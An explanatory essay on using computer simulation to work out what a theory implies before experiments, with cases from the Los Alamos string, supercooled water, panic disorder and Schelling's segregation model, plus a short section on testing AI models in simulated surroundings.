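# Computer simulation as a test of a theory before the experiment

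## What it means to run a theory before testing it

Computer simulation means writing a model of something as a program and running the program step by step to see what the model does. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists pioneered it just after the Second World War, and it has since spread to astrophysics, ecology, economics, epidemiology, sociology and many other fields. Most people know it from forecasts, such as tomorrow's rain or the warming expected by 2100, but researchers can also use it to examine a theory they have not yet tested. A theory usually has implications that the people who proposed it can't see, and running it as a program shows some of these before anyone does an experiment.

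People can follow one rule and usually two, but with thirty parts, each pushing on its neighbours and being pushed back, they lose track within a few rounds, however clear each rule is. The philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that in complex systems of this sort nobody can, in practice, get from the starting conditions to the outcome except by going through the steps. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, noted that physicists were carrying out many difficult experiments merely to establish facts that they ought in principle to have been able to derive from theory. (Both points appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*.) Where physicists had the equations but could not solve them, they were in effect using experiments to do the calculation.

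### A string at Los Alamos

One of the first attempts to do better took place in 1953 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam wanted a problem that was simple to state but needed more calculation than anyone could do with pencil and paper. They chose a vibrating string with fixed ends, which they treated as a row of equal masses with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Lepri, Livi and Ruffo (2023), in *1953*, give the rule for the acceleration of the nth mass:

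aₙ = (xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁) + α[(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²]

Here xₙ is how far the mass has moved from its resting place. The first bracket is the pull of the two springs in proportion to how far they stretch. The second is a small departure from that proportion, and α sets its size. When α is zero, the motion splits into modes, which are patterns of vibration such as a single arch or a double arch, and each mode keeps its energy for ever. When α is above zero, the modes can exchange energy. Physicists expected the energy to spread gradually until each mode had, on average, an equal share, a state called equipartition.

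Mary Tsingou coded the problem and ran it on the laboratory's computer, MANIAC. In one run, with 32 masses and α = 1/4, all the energy started in a single arch. Over about 30,000 cycles of computation, it moved into a few other modes, and then almost all of it returned to the arch. The group reported "very little, if any, tendency toward equipartition". Ulam later wrote that the results differed in kind from what even Fermi had expected. *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (Chazottes and Monticelli, 2022) reproduces the passage.

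The program contained only the rule and a starting position, so the return of the energy was a consequence of the rule. This is an implicit prediction, meaning one that follows from a theory but that nobody had drawn from it before running the program. Some physicists suspected that equipartition would have arrived if MANIAC had kept going. Chazottes and Monticelli think that much longer runs, which Tsingou and James Tuck published in 1972, made this very unlikely. The more recent view that Lepri and colleagues describe gives more support to those who suspected it. At low energies, the chain behaves for a very long time almost exactly like the Toda model, another chain, which mathematicians can solve and which never reaches equipartition. The original chain does drift towards equipartition, but very slowly. The 1953 run therefore showed what the equation implied over the time that the machine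 could cover, but it showed nothing about actual strings, since nobody had measured one.

### Theory, model, simulation, target

A *theory* here is a set of claims about how something works. A *model* is a version of the theory specific enough to calculate with, such as one with 32 masses, fixed ends and α set to 1/4. A *simulation*, in the narrow sense, is a program that takes the model's state at one moment, calculates its state at the next, and repeats. Philosophers often use the word more broadly, for the whole study, from choosing the model to drawing conclusions from the output. The *target* is the real system that researchers hope to learn about.

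Simulations do not have to involve computers. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay to see how engineering schemes would affect the real bay.

A programmer has to add a good deal to a theory before it can run on a computer. Durán (2018), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, separates the specification, the algorithm and the process on the machine, and moving from one to the next involves choices that the theory does not settle. An *auxiliary assumption* is anything the program needs in order to run but the theory does not state. The Los Alamos equation describes smooth motion, but MANIAC could only calculate it in separate time steps, so somebody had to choose the size of the step. A simulation of the atmosphere needs a grid and a rough rule for clouds too small for the grid to show. Even the choice of compiler, the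 software that turns written code into machine instructions, can sometimes change a result. Most of these choices are usually harmless, but a surprising output may come from one of them and have nothing to do with the theory.

Simulations come in three main kinds.

*Equation-based* simulation suits fields such as physics, where an established theory supplies equations for the whole system. The Los Alamos simulation of a string is one example. A storm simulation is another. It treats the air as a continuous fluid, divides it into cells, and updates the wind, pressure and temperature in every cell at each step.

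In an *agent-based* simulation, the programmer gives each individual its own local rules and lets the individuals interact, with no equation for the system as a whole. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, households on a chessboard move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Social scientists use this kind of simulation most, because they seldom have equations for a whole society but often have a view about what one person would do.

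*Monte Carlo* simulation uses random numbers to calculate something. The standard small example is estimating π. The program picks random points in a square that just encloses a circle. The circle covers π/4 of the square, so about that share of the points should land in it. If 785 points out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 4 × 0.785, or 3.14. With 1,000 points, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05 in either direction, and halving that error takes four times as many points. Some philosophers hesitate to call this simulation because the randomness is only in the method of calculation. In other cases, such as the scattering of neutrons, the target also behaves randomly and the program does imitate it. Monte Carlo methods can also be combined with other kinds of simulation, and many agent-based programs draw random numbers at every step.

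### Who takes the blame when the world disagrees

A more important difference lies in what people do with the output, and two cases from the early 1950s show it well.

In 1952 Alan Turing proposed a chemical explanation of how a uniform tissue could develop spots. He imagined two substances, one that makes more of itself and another that suppresses the first and spreads faster. A small excess of the first substance grows where it is, while the suppressor spreads beyond it and stops a second patch from forming too close. Turing doubted that anyone would find a general theory of such processes beyond the equations themselves, and suggested working through particular cases on a digital computer. He did most of his own calculations by hand, with one example from the computer at Manchester, and got a dappled pattern like the markings on an animal's coat. According to Chazottes and Monticelli,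 chemists did not produce such patterns in an experiment until the 1990s.

Turing's equations were a *theory on trial*, meaning a set of claims whose consequences someone is working out so that an experiment can test them. Turing calculated what the theory predicted, and the chemists had to find out whether the prediction was true. If they had set up the right conditions and kept getting a uniform grey, that would have counted against the theory. Running a theory to get predictions that an experiment can test is *derivation use*.

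The other case is the first computer weather forecast, made in 1950. Jule Charney, von Neumann and their colleagues used a simplified equation for the atmosphere and the ENIAC computer to forecast the weather for four days in January and February 1949, then compared the results with the recorded weather. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. *The evolution of turbulence theories and the need for continuous wavelets* (Farge, 2022) reports that the errors were large. The forecasters had trusted the laws of fluid motion from the start and still did, so they blamed the simulation's restrictive assumptions and its grid, whose cells were 736 kilometres across.

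In *stand-in use*, a theory that people already trust runs in place of an experiment or an observation. This is by far the more common of the two uses. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that when simulations rely on theory, the theory is usually well established, and the open question is nearly always whether somebody has applied it well. If the theory is good enough, a simulation can even be more accurate than any experiment, as with simulations of the planets' orbits based on celestial mechanics.

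The same program can serve as an aid to experiment at one time and a substitute for it at another, and nothing in the code shows which. The difference lies in what its users would give up if the output turned out to be wrong. If they haven't decided, they may run an untested theory, get a striking result, and report it as a discovery about the world, when the result shows only what the theory implies. The online notes *Simulations, Models, Forecasts* make the same distinction and warn that a mathematical model can be made to do anything, so theories supported only by models tell us about models. A simulation can still reveal a consequence that existing observations already contradict, in which case those observations refute the theory without a new experiment.

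The two uses need different checks. *Verification* means checking that the program correctly computes what the stated model implies. For the Los Alamos string, one could set α to zero and confirm that the energy stays in the starting mode, as the exact solution requires. *Validation* means checking that the model is close enough to the target for a stated purpose, mainly by comparing its output with measurements.

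A simulation used to derive a theory's predictions needs verification first, because a prediction that comes from a programming error is not the theory's prediction. The theory does not need to be validated beforehand, and hardly could be, since the purpose of the experiment is to compare it with the world. If the auxiliary assumptions are doubtful, however, we cannot tell from a failed prediction where the fault lies. A simulation used as a stand-in for an experiment needs both verification and validation before its results can be trusted. Validation is difficult in this case because it requires measurements, and people mostly want a stand-in where measurements are scarce.

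In practice, the two checks are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Modellers sometimes choose their equations partly so that errors in the equations cancel errors in the step-by-step calculation, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result supports the equations or the calculation. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected to the word "validation" in 1994, arguing that only arguments can be valid and that the term encourages overconfidence. Distinguishing the two checks is still useful, if only because it is easy to confuse a working program with a correct model.

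### When the thing under test is real

Tests of AI systems before release often use a different arrangement, in which the system is real and its surroundings are simulated, much as a real pilot flies through simulated weather in a flight simulator. A company with a *candidate model*, an AI model that it has trained but not yet released, does not need a theory of how the model behaves, because it can run the model itself. The test cannot include what the model will encounter after release, such as customers, their files, and the websites and payment systems it may have permission to use, so the company simulates these. For example, an invented customer makes a request and an imitation mail server accepts the message that the model sends, while the model makes its own choices throughout.

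Testers don't have to ask whether a set of equations describes the AI model correctly, because the test runs the model itself. They do have to ask about the *fidelity* of its surroundings, meaning how closely these reproduce the real ones in the respects that affect the result. A crude page layout may not matter, but an inbox that holds only the three messages relevant to the test might matter a great deal. Testers can sometimes use material from real life. In deployment simulation, for example, they give the candidate model the openings of real past conversations and measure its new replies. If they invent the surroundings instead, such as by having a second AI model play the customer, they need to validate that stand-in like any other.

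Experimenting on the real object does not guarantee that the results apply elsewhere, and this is true in ordinary science too. Galileo rolled real balls down slopes to learn how things fall, and he needed an argument to apply his results about rolling to falling. Philosophers call this the problem of *external validity*: whether what one learns from the system studied holds for the system of interest. For a candidate model, the two systems contain the same software in different surroundings.

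### The order of work

Testing a theory this way takes five stages: specify, check, explore, plan and judge. Researchers first write the theory as rules that a machine can follow, and list every auxiliary assumption they had to add. They check that the program computes what those rules imply. Then they explore, varying the settings and looking for consequences that nobody had drawn, especially ones that survive a change in the auxiliary assumptions. They plan an experiment to test one of these consequences, deciding what to measure, how many times, and which result would count against the theory. Finally, they judge the theory against the real data. Testers of a candidate model can follow much the same order, but they mostly specify and check the model's surroundings.

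The stages overlap, and researchers often return to earlier ones, for example to look for a bug after a puzzling result during exploration. But they have to decide what would count as failure before they see the data, because otherwise they can nearly always find an auxiliary assumption to blame.

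## Writing the theory as a program and checking the program

Outside physics, most theories exist only as prose. People can discuss a theory in that form, but a program needs a number or a rule at every point, including points the theory's author never thought about. The programmer first lists the things in the theory and the quantities that describe them, then writes down how each quantity affects the others. The theory usually lacks some of the necessary rules and the programmer has to fill them in, so the programmer should mark each line as part of the theory or as an auxiliary assumption.

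The psychologist Alex Bavelas studied groups with a game that shows how large these gaps can be. Five people who cannot communicate each choose a number in secret, and they play rounds until their numbers add up to 17. Suppose our theory is that players choose at random. This doesn't specify which numbers they consider. If they notice that 17 divided by five is between 3 and 4, and each tosses a coin to choose one of the two, they have a 10 in 32 chance of winning each round and need about three rounds on average. If they are equally likely to choose any whole number from 0 to 17, they need about 316 rounds.

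The theory seemed to imply something about how long the game would last, but it didn't. This gap in the theory was found before anyone had run a program. It is easy to miss in prose because readers fill it without noticing, and in different ways. Researchers who programmed the game and followed up every choice they could defend ended up with 90 different programs.

Some missing rules concern the subject, such as which numbers players consider, and a psychologist could investigate them. Others concern only the machine, such as how many digits it stores, and the programmer can vary them to check that the result stays the same.

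### Pizza

In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin (2021) describe a path from theory through specification to implementation. The specification is an exact description of the system, often in mathematics, and the implementation is the running code. The hypothesis and the data come after these steps. They think psychologists often go straight from a loose idea to a hypothesis, and so test the hypothesis without knowing whether the theory implies it.

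Their example is an offer from a pizzeria of two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. The theory is that a customer should take whichever order contains more food. For the specification, they treat each pizza as a circle and measure food by area:

two 12-inch pizzas: 2 × π × 6² ≈ 226 square inches

one 18-inch pizza: π × 9² ≈ 254 square inches

The single pizza is larger, which surprises many people who learned the area formula at school. They agree with the specification when they see it, but they had been comparing the number of pizzas instead of their area. Guest and Martin argue that people can know a specification and still be wrong about what it implies until they run it.

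The example also shows the difference between the theory, the specification and the code. Guest and Martin first write the formula for an order of identical pizzas, then rewrite it to add up pizzas of different sizes, which changes the specification but not the theory. Using a different kind of loop to add up the areas changes only the code. But a customer who likes crust might measure food by circumference, and by that measure two 12-inch pizzas are more food than one 18-inch pizza, with about 75 inches of crust to 57. The answer depends on what "more food" means, which the theory left undefined.

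When the output is surprising, Guest and Martin want researchers to return to the earlier steps before continuing. If the program does something the theory forbids, the researchers have to correct the code or tighten the specification. If it does something nobody has seen in the world, the theory may be too loose, or the researchers may have found a prediction worth testing. Guest and Martin also hold that if others cannot rebuild a model from its specification, this raises serious questions about the specification and the theory, even if the original code runs perfectly.

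### A theory of panic

Cognitive behavioural theories explain a panic attack as a loop. Someone notices a pounding heart, takes it as a sign of danger, and becomes more aroused, which makes the danger seem more real. Escaping the situation brings relief but stops the person from learning that the arousal was harmless. In time they may avoid anything likely to cause the arousal. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders*, turned an account of this kind into a computational model of panic disorder. Their supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, gives each equation with its default values and the matching code, so we can see what they had to add to the account.

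| Part of the theory in words | What the program needed as well |
|---|---|
| Arousal and perceived threat increase each other | An S-shaped curve for the effect of arousal on threat, and a speed for each change |
| Believing that arousal is dangerous strengthens the loop | A formula for how far the belief lowers the arousal needed to cause alarm |
| Attacks end | A separate bodily feedback that starts to act at an arousal of around 0.4 |
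| Escape keeps the belief alive | A minimum level of fear for any learning, a threshold for escape, and daily rates of 25% for growth and 10% for decay |
| Avoidance keeps people out of risky situations | A random draw, with at most a one in ten chance of entering such a situation, which then lasts 60 minutes |

The equation for arousal, A, is

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + 0.5 × [(Tₜ + Nₜ − Hₜ) − Aₜ]

where T is perceived threat, N is random disturbance such as the effect of coffee, H is the bodily feedback, and each step is one minute. Zero is the person's normal level of arousal. Suppose that coffee holds N at 0.3 and that arousal starts at 0.3 too. In someone with no belief that arousal is dangerous, threat reaches half its maximum only when arousal reaches 1. At 0.3 they feel almost no threat, and their arousal stays where it is. With the strongest possible belief, the halfway point drops to 0.25. The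 same coffee then takes arousal to about 0.66 after two minutes and past 1 after four.

The most interesting addition is the feedback H, which the supplement describes as an auxiliary hypothesis that arousal cannot stay high indefinitely. If we delete H from the equations, arousal and threat keep each other near 1 even after the coffee has worn off, so the loop alone implies a panic attack that never ends. Everyone who had described the loop in words knew that attacks end, but they had not included a mechanism for this in the loop.

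Other additions have less to do with panic. The program updates the beliefs once every 1,440 steps, or once a simulated day, mainly to save computing time. The supplement adds that sleep plays a part in this sort of learning, which may make daily updating reasonable. The supplement includes no measurements to support the default values, such as the daily rates of 25% and 10%.

Robinaugh and colleagues then tested whether the model could reproduce five basic phenomena of panic disorder. In the 2019 version of the paper, they concluded that the exercise had exposed significant gaps in the understanding of the disorder. The research agenda in the published version begins with areas that need more rigorous description, then turns to new phenomena that the model predicts. I think this is the right order for a theory at this stage, because a simulation gives a value for arousal in every minute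 of every attack, and nobody can tell whether the simulated curve has the right shape without comparable records from patients.

Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Ryan have made the code public as *A Computational Model of Panic Disorder*, a package for the statistics language R, so other researchers can derive predictions from the model themselves. *Improving Treatments for Panic Disorder using Computational Modeling* (Haslbeck, 2023) used the model to design a new therapy that did better than existing ones in simulation. Until somebody tests the therapy on patients, its advantage remains a prediction from the theory combined with everything in the right-hand column of the table.

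### Two hazards

In *The Rewards and Hazards of Computer Simulations* (1993), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky credits simulation with making new ideas unambiguous, working out what complex models imply, and predicting seemingly counterintuitive findings. He also warns that the code may unintentionally differ from the theory, and that a prediction may come from a choice the modeller made for convenience.

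The panic model has a small example of the first. Its random disturbance drifts from minute to minute according to

Nₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/60) × Nₜ + βεₜ

where ε is a fresh random number and β sets the scale. The formula for β contains a quantity σ, which falls as a person avoids more. According to the supplement's prose, ε comes from a standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1. In that case the disturbance has a long-run standard deviation of σ. But in the printed code, ε already has a standard deviation of σ before the program multiplies it by β, so σ enters twice and the disturbance has a standard deviation of σ². For someone who avoids nothing, that is 0.60 instead of 0.78. For someone who avoids as much as possible, it is 0.27 instead of 0.52. Avoidance calms the body by about a third under the prose and by more than half under the code.

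The equation printed between them agrees with the code, so the error may well be in the prose, and it need not affect the article's conclusions. But anyone who rebuilt the model from the prose would get a different one.

The daily learning rates show how the second hazard could arise. If someone's belief that arousal is dangerous stands at 0.5, one severe attack that ends in escape raises it to 0.625. A day with just as much fear but no escape multiplies the belief by 0.9, so the person needs more than two such days to return to 0.5. If a modeller concluded from this that panic disorder is easier to acquire than to lose, the conclusion might be true, but it would follow from the choice of 25% for one rate and 10% for the other. Part of exploring the model is changing these rates to see whether the prediction still holds.

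### Checking the code

Programmers use verification to find errors that make a program compute the wrong thing consistently, which changing the numbers will not reveal. There are several ways to do this.

The simplest check is to run the program on a case with a known answer. Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, a guide to the pitfalls of simulating molecules, recommends comparing the average kinetic energy with the exact value from equipartition, or the pressure of a thin gas with the value from theory. He writes that if the simulation disagrees with an exact result, something is wrong with the simulation. The known cases are usually the easy ones, so this check can miss a mistake that affects only the hard ones.

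Conserved quantities help check a program when nobody knows the right answer. A chain of masses and springs without friction, like the one simulated at Los Alamos, must keep the same total energy however complicated its motion becomes. If the total slowly rises, the time steps are too long or the forces are wrong. A steady total is weaker evidence that the program is right, because a program with the wrong spring strength can also conserve energy.

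The programmer checks whether the time steps are short enough by shortening them and running the program again. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always shrinks at a rate equal to its own size has an exact value of 0.368 at time 1. A program that takes two steps gives 0.250, four steps give 0.316, eight give 0.344 and sixteen give 0.356. Each halving of the step roughly halves the error. Even without the exact answer, one could see the results settling. The same test works for the size of the cells in a grid. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, the individual paths will not settle, so the programmer has to compare averages instead.

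The panic model is a good candidate for this test. In its printed equations, perceived threat reaches its new value in a single one-minute step. In the continuous-time equation that the steps are meant to approximate, it would cover only about 63% of the change in that minute. If the one-minute step is not part of the theory, the simulated attacks should look much the same with steps of a few seconds.

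The size of the system can matter as well as time. A simulated liquid may contain a few hundred molecules, and some effects depend on how few there are. A larger system would test for this, but doubling each side of a three-dimensional box takes at least eight times as much computation. Frenkel suggests halving each side first, which takes an eighth as much computation as the original run. If the result changes, the programmer knows there is a problem.

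The most demanding check is for someone else to write a second program from the specification, without looking at the first. Two programmers are less likely to make the same mistake, though they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If the programs give different results, at least one is wrong or the specification is incomplete, and finding out which can take a long time.

### Seven years of supercooled water

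Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C. In 1976 Austen Angell and Robin Speedy found that it becomes much easier to compress as it cools, as if it were approaching some sudden change. Below about −40 °C it freezes almost at once, so they could not see what the change was. In the early 1990s Gene Stanley's group proposed that very cold water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes the dispute that followed.

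Both sides used the same model of water, called ST2, which treats each molecule as a rigid body with four electric charges. They disagreed about whether ST2 has two liquid forms. Researchers test this by calculating the free energy at each density. The liquid readily takes densities with low free energy, so each minimum is a stable or temporarily stable form. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two liquid minima. David Chandler, a theorist at Berkeley, and his student David Limmer found one. The two groups discovered the disagreement at a conference in 2011.

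The groups agreed to exchange fixed arrangements of molecules to confirm that they were using the same model. This was a sensible test of the forces, but it could not detect the fault, which was in how one program set the molecules moving, because a fixed arrangement contains no motion.

In *The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition in atomistic models* (2011), Limmer and Chandler at Berkeley argued that the second liquid was really ice that had not finished forming, and that the Princeton simulations had not run for long enough. This was plausible because their own method was faster. In the second part of the paper (2013), they estimated that it was about a hundred times as efficient as ordinary molecular dynamics, which follows the molecules as they move.

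Evidence accumulated against the ice explanation. Sciortino, Saika-Voivod and Poole (2011) used another method in *Study of the ST2 model of water* and found two liquids with no sign of crystals forming. The Princeton group hired Jeremy Palmer, who made its code three or four times faster, and the second liquid still appeared. By 2014 the group had repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods. It had also followed the light liquid as it turned to ice and back, and found the same landscape in both directions, which should not happen if the liquid is only half-formed ice. Chandler (2014) still called the claim of two liquids unjustified in *Illusions of phase coexistence*.

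Palmer had publicly suggested in 2013 that the Berkeley code contained a bug, but he could not show this without the code. The Princeton group asked for it, and later published its own code in the hope that Berkeley would do the same. Its requests went unanswered for more than two years. Limmer says that he was willing to share the code but had nobody to help him prepare it for outsiders. In 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group requested them, appealed to the journal's editors, and received a working version. Palmer took about a week to find three or four suspicious places in the code, and he and his colleagues took a few months to test them.

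The fault was in the method that made the program fast. It is called hybrid Monte Carlo. The program gives the molecules random velocities, lets them move for a short time, and then accepts or rejects the new arrangement. It accepts with probability

min[1, exp(−(ΔK + ΔU)/kT)]

where ΔK and ΔU are the changes in the energy of motion and of position, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This rule gives correct results only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of speeds that molecules have at that temperature. In the 2013 paper Limmer and Chandler wrote that theirs did. But their program produced velocities by swapping those of atoms between pairs of molecules, and this went wrong because the molecules were rigid.

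Palmer, Poole and colleagues report in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water* that, with the temperature set to 300 kelvin (about 27 °C), the error made the molecules move from place to place as if at about 597 kelvin and rotate as if at about 3. A rigid water molecule can move in three directions and turn in three, so the two figures average exactly 300. A programmer who checked only the total energy of motion at the start of each trial would have found nothing wrong. Frenkel's equipartition test catches the error only if the programmer applies it to movement and rotation separately.

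Overall, the simulated water behaved as if it were tens of degrees hotter than the temperature it was set to, and at that higher temperature ST2 has only one liquid form. The Princeton group reproduced Berkeley's published result by running the Berkeley code unchanged, and a second valley appeared when the group corrected only the starting velocities. This test is strong evidence because it explains the old result as well as producing the new one. The group published it in 2018, the year after Chandler died, as *Comment on "The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition"* (Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues).

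Limmer did not accept this conclusion, arguing that programmers don't in principle have to choose starting velocities in one particular way. Palmer and colleagues agree, but point out that anyone who chooses them differently has to change the acceptance rule to match, and the Berkeley program kept the standard rule. Limmer's formal reply did not pass peer review. The technical account comes mostly from the Princeton group, one side of the dispute, but Physics Today reports that other groups have since confirmed the Princeton calculations.

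Much of the delay was avoidable. Palmer complained that nobody could have reproduced the Berkeley method from the published paper. An easy comparison would also have shown that something was wrong, because the average energies from the Berkeley program differed clearly from those another group had obtained with ordinary molecular dynamics.

This work settled what ST2 implies. When Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether it had brought anyone closer to knowing if real water has two liquid forms, he said no. APS Physics has since described simulations by Thomas Gartner and colleagues, also at Princeton, as the strongest computational support so far for the two forms, but the Princeton group says only experiments can decide the question.

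### Rebuilding agent-based models

The water groups at least shared an exact model. Agent-based models often begin as a few paragraphs about what individuals do, and they regularly give different results when people rebuild them.

In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a model in which agents help others who resemble them. Each agent has a number, called a tag, and a tolerance, and it helps another agent if their tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. Helping became common even though the agents remembered nothing about one another. Two years later Bruce Edmonds and David Hales each wrote a program from the published description. The two programs gave matching results, but these differed from the published figures. Edmonds and Hales traced the difference to what happens when two agents with equal scores compete to reproduce, which the description had left unclear.

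They also found that the helping almost disappeared when they changed "no more than" to "less than". Under the original rule, agents with identical tags have to help each other, however low their tolerance. The result therefore depended on agents being unable to refuse help to others with the same tag, although it had looked like a consequence of tolerance towards similar agents.

The panic model contains a similar mismatch. When escape behaviour is exactly at its threshold of 0.25, the equation makes the belief that arousal is dangerous shrink, but the code makes it grow. This hardly matters, because escape behaviour varies continuously and almost never equals exactly 0.25. In the tag model, though, exact ties are common because offspring usually inherit their parents' tags. Whether such a detail is harmless depends on the model, and often the only way to find out is to change it.

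In 2005, José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo found a different problem with Axelrod's well-known model of how social norms survive. They could get the opposite of his results by running the model for longer, altering some settings slightly, or changing assumptions he had made arbitrarily. His conclusion could fail even if the two programs agreed, because he had drawn it from a small number of short runs.

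Researchers who replicate a model also need to decide what counts as the same result. Robert Axtell and colleagues proposed three standards in 1996. The strictest requires identical numbers, which is rarely possible when two programs draw different random numbers. The next requires statistically indistinguishable results. The loosest requires only the same relationships between variables, such as more helping whenever tolerance rises. A replication can meet the loosest standard and fail the others, so saying that a model "replicated" means little without stating which standard was met.

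To make models easier to rebuild, Volker Grimm and a large group of fellow modellers, mostly ecologists, published the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol in 2006. The overview covers the model's purpose, its entities and their quantities, and the order in which things happen. The design concepts include what the agents can sense, how they adapt, and where chance comes in. The details give the starting conditions, any outside data, and every rule in full. The protocol was revised in 2010 and 2020.

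The fixed headings make some omissions easy to spot. A description of the panic model would have to include the once-a-day update under the order of events, and a description of the tag model would have to cover how agents reproduce. But an ODD description is still largely prose, and its author can leave out a tie-breaking rule without noticing that the program has one. The description works best alongside the published code, because a replicator can then write a new program from the description alone and open the original only when the two programs give different results.

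## Finding out what the theory predicts

A checked program still needs a specific value for each parameter, and a theory usually leaves many of these values open. A single run uses one value for each, so its result shows only what the theory permits. A result is a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every combination of values the theory allows. Otherwise a failed experiment would rule out only some combinations, and supporters of the theory could choose others.

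In the game where five people try to reach a total of 17, the theory that players choose at random doesn't predict how long a game lasts. It could be about three rounds or about 316, depending on which numbers the players consider. But the theory does predict that the chance of winning is the same in round 50 as in round 1, whichever numbers they consider. This prediction is worth testing, because the theory would be wrong in either case if real groups got better with practice.

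### When one run is enough

A single simulation run can refute a claim that something must happen, or that it can't, by producing a counterexample.

The Los Alamos run in which the string's energy returned to the single arch showed that a small departure from proportional springs does not guarantee that energy spreads within the time MANIAC could simulate. One counterexample could not show how general the result was, so Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou ran more simulations. They replaced the squared term with a cubed one, tried springs whose stiffness changes abruptly at a certain stretch, and went from 32 masses up to 64. The energy showed little tendency to spread in any of these cases. Later work found that it does spread quickly if the chain starts with enough energy.

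The other famous case concerns freezing. In 1957 Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, simulated hard spheres, which affect one another only when they collide, like billiard balls. The simulated spheres froze without the attraction that might seem necessary to form a solid. Frenkel points out that until then it was not obvious that such spheres could freeze.

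Alder and Wainwright put 32 spheres, and later 108, in a box where a sphere that left through one side came back through the opposite one. The spheres started in a regular crystal arrangement and moved off in random directions. Since they travel in straight lines between collisions, the program could work out which two would meet next, jump to that moment, and repeat, so it needed no time step. At intermediate densities, the pressure stayed at one level for a long time, often thousands of collisions, and then jumped to another. At the lower level, each sphere rattled about between its neighbours, as in a solid, while at the higher level the spheres changed places, as in a liquid. Wood and Jacobson at Los Alamos got matching results using Monte Carlo instead of following the motion, so the jump did not come from the method.

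Hard spheres crystallise at high density because a regular arrangement leaves each sphere more room to move than a disordered one does. Crystallising doesn't lower their energy, which is the same in every arrangement without overlaps. Later simulations found that the spheres are fluid until they fill 49.4% of the volume and fully crystalline from 54.5%, with fluid and crystal coexisting in between.

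Atoms are not hard spheres, so the experiment had to wait for a better material. In 1986 Peter Pusey and William van Megen used plastic spheres about 0.6 micrometres across, suspended in a liquid and thinly coated to stop them sticking together. As they raised the concentration, the samples went from fluid to a mixture of fluid and crystal, and then to crystal throughout. They could not measure the exact volume of the coated spheres, so they set the concentration at which crystals first appeared to 49.4%, the value from the simulations, and calculated the others from it. This guaranteed agreement at that point. The real test was the concentration at which the last of the fluid disappeared, which was close to 54%, against 54.5% in the simulations. The most concentrated samples stayed glassy and never fully crystallised. This does not contradict the theory, which describes the final resting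 state, because the spheres may be too crowded to reach that state.

### A chessboard city

In *Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1969) also wanted to show that something was possible, in his case that mild preferences can produce strong segregation. If they can, a city's segregation is much weaker evidence about its residents' preferences than we might think.

Runestone Academy's *Schelling's Model* describes a version in which roughly equal numbers of red and blue households live on a grid, with about 10% of the houses empty. Each house has eight neighbouring houses. A household is happy if at least two of its neighbours are its own colour, and the program repeatedly picks a household at random and moves it if it is unhappy. When the households start in random positions, about 6% are unhappy at first. If households instead need at least half of their neighbours to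 be their own colour, about 42% are unhappy at first.

Households that want at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group would be content in an evenly mixed area. Yet American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* reports that they end up in enclaves where that share is about 80%.

On a full board where red and blue alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every household away from the edges has four neighbours of its own colour at its corners and four of the other colour at its sides. Each of these households is content, because exactly half its neighbours share its colour. If one red household leaves, each of the four red households at its corners has three like neighbours out of seven, or 43%, and wants to move. When one of these goes, its own red neighbours fall short in turn, so a single departure is enough to upset a mixed city in which everyone was content.

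Schelling's result is possible, but the theory predicts it only if it still occurs when we vary everything that "people prefer some neighbours like themselves" leaves unspecified. The size of the neighbourhood seems to matter little. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009) compares neighbourhoods of 8 and 24 houses on a 30 × 30 grid with 10% of the houses empty, and finds the same kinds of outcome as long as a neighbourhood is much smaller than the city. In its simulations, it also makes no difference whether each household considers the houses around its own or a fixed block it shares with others.

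The strength of the preference and the number of empty houses matter a great deal. Laetitia Gauvin and colleagues mapped the outcomes for combinations of the two in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model* (2009), and *Space Matters* (2018) gives the approximate boundaries:

| Share of like neighbours wanted | Share of houses empty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Any | No segregation |
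| Above 50% | Above 65% | Separate communities with wide empty areas between them |
| Above 70% | Below 20% | Frozen: everyone is unhappy and nobody can move |
| Most values in between | Most values in between | Segregated communities next to each other |

A simulated city with very tolerant households stays mixed, and one with very intolerant households freezes. The two look alike in a snapshot because households in both stay close to their random starting positions. *A Schelling model with a variable treshold in a closed city* (2021), which uses a 50 × 50 grid with 6% of the houses empty, distinguishes them by how many attempted moves succeed. Nearly all succeed in the mixed city, while few do in the frozen one. A researcher who recorded only a segregation score would have put both cities in the same category.

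The frozen city is an odd result because very intolerant people stay mixed. American Scientist states that if everyone is absolutely intolerant, total segregation is the only stable outcome. Both can be true, because people in the frozen city all want to leave but have nowhere to go. They are stuck only because the program requires a new house to satisfy them fully. If they would accept one that was merely better than their own, the city might well start to segregate. According to the notes to *The Schelling model of segregation*, an online version of the program, changing how a household judges a new location can change the outcome dramatically. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) explores these choices, including where households search, how many houses they may look at, and whether they move regardless of what they find.

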